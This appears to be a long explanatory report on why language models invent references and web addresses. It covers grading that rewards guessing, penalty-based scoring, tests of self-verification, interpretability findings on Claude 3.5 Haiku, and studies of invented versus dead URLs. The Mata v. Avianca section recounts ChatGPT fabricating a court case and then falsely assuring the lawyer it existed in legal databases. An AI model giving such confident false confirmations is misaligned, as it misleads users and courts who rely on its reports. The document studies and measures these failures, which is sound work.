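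The theorems allow for a system that never makes errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple one that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is not calibrated, but a chatbot doesn't have to be. Calibration is a by-product of pretraining, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training. The theorems explain why errors arise in pretraining, but not why they persist through later training.

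### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that gives a reference with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while a model that abstains scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

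The effect shows up in OpenAI's own models. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If graders deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

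Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that special tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing.

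This argument is plausible but indirect. It shows that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show that pursuing higher scores made any particular model invent references. None of the ten benchmarks tests references, so a habit of guessing would have to carry over from mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Developers can also resist the pressure. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, came from a company that competes on the same benchmarks.

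### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors, as some school and university entrance exams have done. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The threshold t is how sure the model should be before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

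p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So a guess helps only if p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint. The reference with a 30% chance of being right now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

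| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score, 30% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

No single penalty suits every situation. A wrong reference does little harm in a brainstorming session but can be expensive in a court filing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. They call this an "open rubric".

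Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would change which models look best. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The table compares the average scores with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
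| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also lowered every score under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. It raised every score when the grading included a stated penalty for wrong answers.

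The scheme would need changing for references, because a reference can be partly right. If a grader marks the whole reference wrong over one bad page number, the model may score best by leaving out a paper that the reader could easily have found. Grading each detail separately would reward the model for giving the title and omitting an uncertain page number.

### Who had adopted penalties by late 2026

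Some developers and testers already score models this way. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes its own scoring scheme and names two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that also take abstentions into account. Several research projects, including TruthRL, train models with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

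But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also describes these training methods as isolated, because the tests used after training still grade answers as right or wrong. Some tests of factual accuracy now penalize wrong answers, but there is little sign that the main general benchmarks have changed. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The rules don't assign numbers to these outcomes, so they don't settle how sure a model should be before it answers.

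### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with such a rule, also points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not give the model that knowledge.

The four leading models responded to the stated rule. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, and with a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. But they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

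Smaller models may abstain because of the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models on trivia questions. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

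Training only partly helped. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5%.

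Moon also had a program, rather than the models, decide which answers to keep. The program asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. It kept fewer answers as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the program kept too many wrong answers at 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

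## Can a model tell that a reference is invented?

A chatbot may wrongly confirm an invented reference when a user asks whether it is real. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT about a court case it had given him. ChatGPT had made the case up, but it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

Schwartz was working for Roberto Mata, who had sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to show that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. Judge Castel lists his prompts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first asked for an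 argument, and the answer cited no cases. He later typed prompts such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with invented ones.

One of these was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It came with a court, a year and the names of three real judges, although one of them sat on a different court. The docket number and page reference belonged to two other cases. ChatGPT's text of the decision began with a wrongful-death claim and then became a dispute about an overbooked flight.

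Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In his *Affidavit* of May 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggests that he asked before relying on the cases in court. In June he said he had asked only after the court demanded an explanation, when he already suspected the case was fake. He also admitted that he had looked for *Varghese* elsewhere without finding it. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000.

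ChatGPT generated its reassurance by the same token-by-token prediction that had produced the case. The conversation probably already included a detailed account of the case, and people who have just described a case in detail usually stand by it, so "yes" was a likely continuation. ChatGPT can't have found the case in the databases it named, because the case wasn't in them.

A model's "yes" to the question "Is this reference real?" is some evidence that the reference is real if the model says "yes" more often for real references than for invented ones. Researchers can measure the difference.

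### Asking who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models of that time could tell that a reference was invented. They picked 200 computing topics at random from a standard classification and had six models name five works on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99.

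By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) 59.6%, and the older GPT-3 73.6%. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 invented between 66.2% and 76.7%.

The researchers then asked each model about the titles it had generated. They asked directly whether each work exists, using three wordings ten times each, and recorded how often the model answered "yes". They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote the work. They repeated that question in three separate sessions, so that no answer could draw on an earlier one, and had the model rate the overlap between the author lists from 0% to 100%. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions to see whether their stories match.

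One of the titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When the researchers asked whether it existed, the model answered "yes". When they asked who wrote it, the model's answers included three different lists:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears in more than one list, so each comparison scores 0% and so does the average. The indirect check therefore marks the title as invented.

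Asking a model for a paper's author list in separate sessions can help reveal an invented reference. The model tends to repeat a list it has memorised, while invented lists, like invented titles, vary between sessions. Asking whether the paper exists allows only two answers, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will do so for real and invented papers alike.

One way to compare the methods is to pick one real and one invented title at random and see how often each method scores the real one higher. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. With GPT-4, the indirect question scored the real title higher 87.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the best direct question, which asked whether the work existed. With ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect question beat all the direct ones. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model. But Agrawal and colleagues found the checks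 ineffective with GPT-3 and the two smaller versions of Llama 2.

GPT-4 therefore had some information about which titles were real that it did not use when it wrote them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that changing how models generate text could reduce invented references, perhaps without changing what the models learn. But the method is a weak practical test for its price. The experiments cost $412, and the researchers call their methods "impractically expensive" and accept that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate. Naser's program, which examines only the text of a reference and does not question a model, reached a similar success rate on different data.

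The indirect check also fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, GPT-4 named John Tukey in two of three answers. Tukey wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The communication complexity survey could have passed this check in the same way, because Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a real textbook with almost the same title. Asking a second model might not help, since it could easily make the same guess.

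The opposite failure occurs when a model can reproduce a real title but not its author list. This may be common, because Topaz and colleagues found that models often name a real paper, get the first author right and invent the rest. A check that compares full author lists would give many of these papers a low score. Comparing only first authors would raise some of those scores, but it would also pass more invented titles with an obvious author.

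### How well newer models judge references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) asked twelve newer models directly whether references were genuine. Its main test has 1,119 computer science references, some genuine and others fabricated or corrupted. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering genuine references, for example by swapping two papers' author lists or changing a word or two in a title. The models judged each reference once and could not look anything up.

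The first two columns of figures below show the results for six of the models. The last two apply those results to a list in which a quarter of the references are faulty. If that list had 100 references, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 23 of the 25 faulty ones and 12 of the 75 genuine ones. About two thirds of its flags would be right, and about 2 of the 66 references it approved would be faulty.

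| Model | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right | Approved references that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 76% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 66% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 65% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 40% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 30% | 9% |

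Approval from some models is much stronger evidence that a reference is genuine than approval from others. Before any check, a reference on this list has a 25% chance of being faulty. If Claude Opus 4.7 approves it, that chance falls to 4%, but if Gemini 2.5 Pro approves it, the chance only falls to 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches as many faulty references as Opus, but it also flags most of the genuine ones.

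The models did best on faults that anyone could spot, such as placeholder names in the author field. They did worst on swapped authors and slightly altered titles, which look normal to anyone who doesn't remember the exact record. Asking a model directly therefore works least well on the references most likely to deceive a reader.

Many models also treat unfamiliar papers as invented. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of older genuine papers and 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no worse on the newer papers than on the older ones, but they may have memorised some of the newer papers because their training data is more recent than that of most of the other models.

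The same model can also give quite different results at different times. Rewording the question shifted the rate at which a model flagged genuine references by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same test. Kim and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the online services they used to access the models.

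GPT-5.1 still raised many false alarms when it could look references up. With up to five database searches per reference, it caught 96.7% of the faulty ones but also flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though no database covers everything.

These results may overstate how well a model would do for someone in Schwartz's position. The models were mostly judging references that the researchers had altered, whereas Schwartz asked ChatGPT about a case it had invented. A model invents a reference because it rates the parts as likely, and it may rate the finished reference as likely for the same reasons.

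### One error traced inside a model

Tests of a model's answers can't show why it answers one question and declines another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it, so the reference was corrupted rather than fabricated. They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

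To find out why, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's calculations with 30 million units called features. Each feature is active for only some kinds of text, and can often be labeled by looking at the passages that activate it. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the network produced an answer. They then tested the resulting hypothesis about Haiku by turning features up or down in Haiku itself to see whether its answer changed.

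They worked out the basic mechanism with two questions about sport. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan but said it had no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. The researchers explain the difference in four steps:

1. The chat format, with a user's question and an assistant's reply, activates "can't answer" features. These push Haiku towards an apology and are active by default.
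2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that particular person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers the question.

Post-training probably created this default of declining to answer. Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a reasonable guess for a model that has learned to predict text. So post-training can teach a model to decline, even if right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing.

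None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified were active for Batson, so Haiku declined by default. Several were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and they weakened the "can't answer" features. Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without having a paper associated with it. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a likely continuation.

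The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features.

| Person in the question | Normal response | Change to the "known" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Turned down | Sometimes expresses uncertainty, with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Turned up | Makes up an answer |
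| Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Turned down | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy test matters most here because it starts from an error Haiku made on its own. Reducing the suspected cause made the error go away.

If other models work similarly, the riskiest requests may be about people or topics that a model recognises but whose publications it has not memorised. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated fewer references on depression than on less-studied disorders, which is compatible with this explanation. A model may be more willing to answer questions on a very familiar topic, but it has also memorised more of the papers.

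The evidence for the mechanism is still limited, and it explains only one wrong reference from one small model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present cases where it worked. They had to change the features by large amounts compared with normal activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. In one test, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The study also did not trace a request that names a topic rather than an author, which is how people usually ask for references.

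### Signs of recognition in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three small models: two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

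Some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones, regardless of the type of item. In the smaller Gemma model, a "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while an "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown items. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost all of them. When they altered its weights so it could no longer produce this feature, it declined far fewer. Turning up the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The changes were again large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. The effects were similar but weaker in the other two models.

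Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, but the features also affected when the chat version declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to use a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model learned in pretraining.

They also tried a question much like Schwartz's, in the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma's answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items, and turning up the "known" feature pushed them only slightly further towards "yes". Gemma's internal features thus separated known from unknown items quite well, but its answers about its own knowledge did not. The same may have been true of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, though this experiment can't show it.

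A different feature, in an earlier small Gemma model, gave some warning of errors before the model began its answer. It is normally active in text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. When a question the model got right was paired with one it got wrong, the feature's activity correctly identified which was which about 73% of the time. Developers could use this signal to decide when a model should decline to answer, but at this accuracy it would also block many correct answers.

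Some newer models decline more often, but they don't always decline the right requests. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests but still fabricated 21.3% of the references it gave. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated only about 13%.

If Opus had declined mainly when it was about to invent something, the references it gave should have been unusually reliable. The comparison is rough, because the two models may have memorised different papers and the researchers did not test every model on the same number of passages. Opus may also have declined many requests it could have answered correctly. To find out, researchers would have to make it answer those requests and check the references.

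## Web addresses: invented links and dead pages

A reader can often find a paper from a corrupted reference by searching for its title. A corrupted URL is less useful, because one wrong character usually leads to an error page or a different page. Chatbots also find URLs harder to produce from memory than titles, because URLs often contain arbitrary parts that may appear only once in the training data.

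### The parts a model can guess

In June 2024, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked ChatGPT for links to famous investigations by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. ChatGPT gave false links to stories from at least ten of these publishers, including the Associated Press, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which could search the web.

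One request was about Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that companies had used to train AI. ChatGPT correctly said that Alex Reisner had broken the story in *The Atlantic*, but its link was only partly right.

| Part of the URL | ChatGPT's link | A real link to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Section | technology | technology |
| Year and month | 2023/09 | 2023/09 |
| Headline words | books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement | books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement |
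| Article number | 675324 | 675363 |

ChatGPT got the section and date right, both of which follow from facts about the article. The headline words are harder to predict because an editor chose them from many that would have fitted. Nobody could work out the article number from the story, but ChatGPT came within 39 of it. *The Atlantic* probably numbers its articles roughly in order, so others from the same month would have similar numbers.

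This link opened another technology story from September 2023 instead of an error page, presumably because the website looks up articles by number and ignores the headline words in the URL. An automatic check for error pages would therefore count this invented link as working.

A mistake earlier in an answer can also carry over into the link. Nieman Lab asked a version of ChatGPT without web access for *The Atlantic*'s 2019 investigation of a film director. ChatGPT dated the story to October 2014, and its link opened an October 2014 article about the militant group Boko Haram. Once the model had written the wrong date, it was likely to repeat that date in the URL.

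Links that ChatGPT placed in parentheses after a statement were much more accurate than links elsewhere in its answers. Links broke most often when Nieman Lab asked for the address of a story that ChatGPT had already identified and summarised. Perhaps a program copied the links in parentheses from search results while the model wrote the others itself. OpenAI declined to explain the difference, and said it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised publishers. ChatGPT also gave some correct links. Nieman Lab did not attempt a full audit, so its test provides examples of broken links but not an error rate.

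### A date hidden in a false link

The FT's links identify each article with 32 characters, made up of digits and letters from a to f, and contain no words from the headline. When Nieman Lab asked for the FT's original story about fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, ChatGPT gave a link that contained the identifier 44dcb5d2-2a29-11e9-b2e4-601dbf7d9eff and led to an error page. If a model recalled each character correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole identifier right only about 72% of the time.

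ChatGPT's identifier is well formed. It follows the rules for a universally unique identifier, or UUID, a type of label that RFC Editor's *RFC 9562* defines. The 1 at the start of the third group marks it as version 1, which includes the time at which a computer created the label. According to Docs.rs' *uuid 1.20.0*, the documentation for a software library, the time is a count of 100-nanosecond ticks since the start of 15 October 1582. Anyone can decode it:

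1. Remove the version digit from the third group and put the first three groups in reverse order. This gives 1e9, 2a29 and 44dcb5d2, or the hexadecimal number 1e92a2944dcb5d2.
2. Convert this to an ordinary number, which gives 137,687,620,348,851,666 ticks.
3. Subtract the 122,192,928,000,000,000 ticks between 15 October 1582 and 1 January 1970, the date from which most computers count time. This leaves about 1,549,469,235 seconds.
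4. Add those seconds to the start of 1970. The result is 6 February 2019, at 16:07 UTC.

Genuine FT links suggest that these dates fall close to the date of publication. ITF (2018), a press listing from the International Transport Forum, includes FT articles published on 25 October and 7 November 2018, and their identifiers decode to 23 October and 5 November. The Financial Times' *Wirecard the timeline* (2020) includes a link that decodes to 30 January 2019. Tobitt (2019), in *FT says German criminal probe into journalist is ‘smokescreen’*, gives the same date for the start of the FT's reports on Wirecard's accounts.

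The date in the false link is therefore plausible. It also matches ChatGPT's statement that the FT broke the story in February 2019, although the reports began on 30 January.

The match could be a coincidence. The characters "11e9" appear in every version 1 identifier created between mid-December 2018 and early November 2019, so a model could easily learn to associate them with 2019. If it then picked the second group at random, the identifier would have about a 9% chance of decoding to a date in February. The model may instead have learned which characters go with which month, or combined parts of several real identifiers.

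Knowing the right day would not have helped much, because a day contains 864 billion ticks and the last two groups of characters do not depend on the date. Some other FT links use version 4 identifiers, which are almost entirely random and contain no date.

The FT may also have published an article at this address and later removed it, which would lead to the same error page. A saved copy in a web archive would prove that the page had existed, but the lack of one would not prove that ChatGPT invented the link.

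### Separating invented URLs from dead ones

Link rot is common enough that an error page alone is weak evidence that a chatbot invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites two earlier measurements. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig found in 2014 that more than 70% of the URLs in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the cited material. In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had become inaccessible.

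Rao and colleagues used two tests to separate invented URLs from dead ones:

- **Live-page test.** A program requests the page. The URL fails if the website returns an error code, the connection fails or no answer arrives in time. The exception is code 403, "forbidden", which websites often send to programs but not to human visitors.
- **Archive test.** The program looks up each failed URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the URL counts as dead. If it has none, the URL counts as invented.

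They applied these tests to ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Another team had already collected the systems' answers to 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The last two columns add up to the share that failed, apart from rounding.

| System | Type | URLs | Failed to open | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search chatbot | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Search chatbot | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
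| OpenAI Deep Research | Deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search chatbot | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search chatbot | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Search chatbot | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Search chatbot | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Search chatbot | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search | Search chatbot | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
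| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The GPT samples are so small that the differences between those four systems may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's invented share, for example, runs from 3.0% to 7.7%.

The abstract gives 53,090 URLs for this part of the study, but the ten rows add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the original collection, 13 of which Rao and colleagues excluded. They excluded three of the 13 because the test had marked all their URLs as invented and the live-page test had produced no usable result. Gemini's deep research agent supplied almost half of the remaining URLs.

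### Do deep research agents invent more links?

Rao and colleagues found that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their URLs, compared with 4.8% for the eight search chatbots. But Gemini's agent produced nearly three quarters of the agents' URLs, so the combined rate mostly reflects that agent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 13.3% of its URLs as a deep research agent and 4.8% as a search chatbot. OpenAI's deep research agent, by contrast, invented 3.5%, a smaller share than any of the company's four search chatbots.

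Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of several retrieved addresses as it writes a long report, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea because the companies do not publish how their systems work.

A long report can contain several bad links even when the rate is low. Gemini's agent gave about 113 URLs per task and, by this measure, about 15 of them were invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two were invented.

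Newer models have done better in a simpler test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search and checked whether the cited pages opened. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94.1% and 100% of cited pages opened, depending on the model. The test counted blocked pages as failures and did not separate dead URLs from invented ones. The models ran in the researchers' own agent, so the results don't show whether Google has fixed its deep research product.

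Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls (actions such as running a search) from 2 to 150 for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links opened at every limit, with no downward trend as the limit rose. More searching therefore does not seem to produce more bad links by itself.

But the links became less likely to support the claims beside them. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. A language model made these judgements, after the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand. Checking only whether links open would have missed the decline.

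### What it means to have no dead URLs

Four of the OpenAI search chatbots cited no dead URLs. Rao and colleagues consider this a sign that the chatbots' invented links did not come from search results. A search engine's index always includes some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should cite a few dead ones. By the same reasoning, the dead URLs from Claude and OpenAI's agent suggest that those systems did retrieve pages.

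The zeros are unlikely to be due to chance. The four chatbots gave 1,421 URLs. At the lowest rate of dead links among the other systems, 0.8%, we would expect about eleven of those to be dead.

However, writing URLs from memory doesn't explain the zeros either. A model's training data are usually older than a search index, so they should contain more addresses that have since stopped working. A model that reproduces addresses from its training data would therefore cite more dead pages. To produce only live and invented URLs, it would have to reproduce only the addresses of pages that are still online.

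The archive test may have failed for these four systems. Some OpenAI products add a tracking tag to the end of each link. The Wayback Machine may have saved a page under its plain address but have no copy under the address with the tag. The test would then count a dead page as invented. If this happened here, the zeros reflect the links' format rather than their origin.

### Why the invented rates may be too high

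The Wayback Machine has not saved every page. If a real page disappears before the archive saves a copy, the test counts its dead URL as invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but still call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly on the mistaken grounds that gaps in the archive may make invented URLs look dead.

They also say that they didn't count blocked pages as failures. To check this decision, they opened a sample of unclassified URLs in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned code 403, 99.7% belonged to working pages or websites. This supports excluding blocked pages, but it doesn't make the failure rate for the remaining URLs a lower bound.

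Tests can also mistake invented links for real ones. The invented *Atlantic* link would pass a live-page test that follows redirects, and a website that blocks programs may return code 403 for a page that never existed.

A newer study gives some idea of how many real pages the archive test mislabels. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to links in 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users. By their count, ChatGPT invented 1.9% of the URLs it cited, DeepSeek 1.7%, Claude 1.2% and Grok 0.3%.

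Amani and colleagues could also see whether each URL had appeared in the chatbot's search results. For ChatGPT, the test labelled 2.00% of the URLs from search results as invented, but only 0.97% of the rest, which the model presumably generated from its training. A search engine normally returns pages it has found on the web, so most of that 2.00% are probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved a copy.

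The rate for URLs from memory was probably low because most of these links went to a few popular websites, above all Wikipedia, whose page addresses follow from its article titles. Claude's rate was higher, at 3.1%, but that was only 8 of 259 links. DeepSeek's records attach citations only to search results, so the data would not include any links it wrote from memory.

We can use these results for a rough correction. Among the ChatGPT search results that had disappeared, the archive had no copy of 3,190 and a copy of 2,566. If all of them had once been real pages, there were about 1.24 unarchived pages for every archived one. Applying this ratio to the ten systems that Rao and colleagues tested gives very different results for different systems:

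- **Claude and OpenAI's deep research agent.** All of their "invented" URLs could be real pages that the archive had missed.
- **Gemini's deep research agent.** Missed pages would account for about 6.5 percentage points of its 13.3%, leaving about 7% invented.
- **Gemini's search chatbots.** About 3.5% would still be invented.
- **The four OpenAI search chatbots.** The correction has no effect because they had no dead URLs from which to estimate the missed ones.

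This correction assumes that the archive covers both sets of pages equally well, which may be wrong because the research tasks were partly in Chinese and the donated conversations covered everyday subjects. Still, the correction suggests that Gemini's agent invented a substantial share of its links, while the evidence against Claude and OpenAI's agent is weak.

For their second dataset, Rao and colleagues gave 2,177 expert questions from 32 fields to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 168,021 URLs from the records of the search tools rather than from the text of the answers, so the models had little or no opportunity to invent them. Even so, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's URLs, 9.4% of Claude's and 4.2% of Gemini's failed to open. These rates are similar to those for nine of the ten systems in the table, so a failure rate of 5% to 10% is not in itself a sign of invention.

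The failure rate also varied by field, from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. For Claude, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Because the URLs came from search tools, these differences probably have more to do with the websites than with the models. Rao and colleagues note that health organisations often revise and move their pages.

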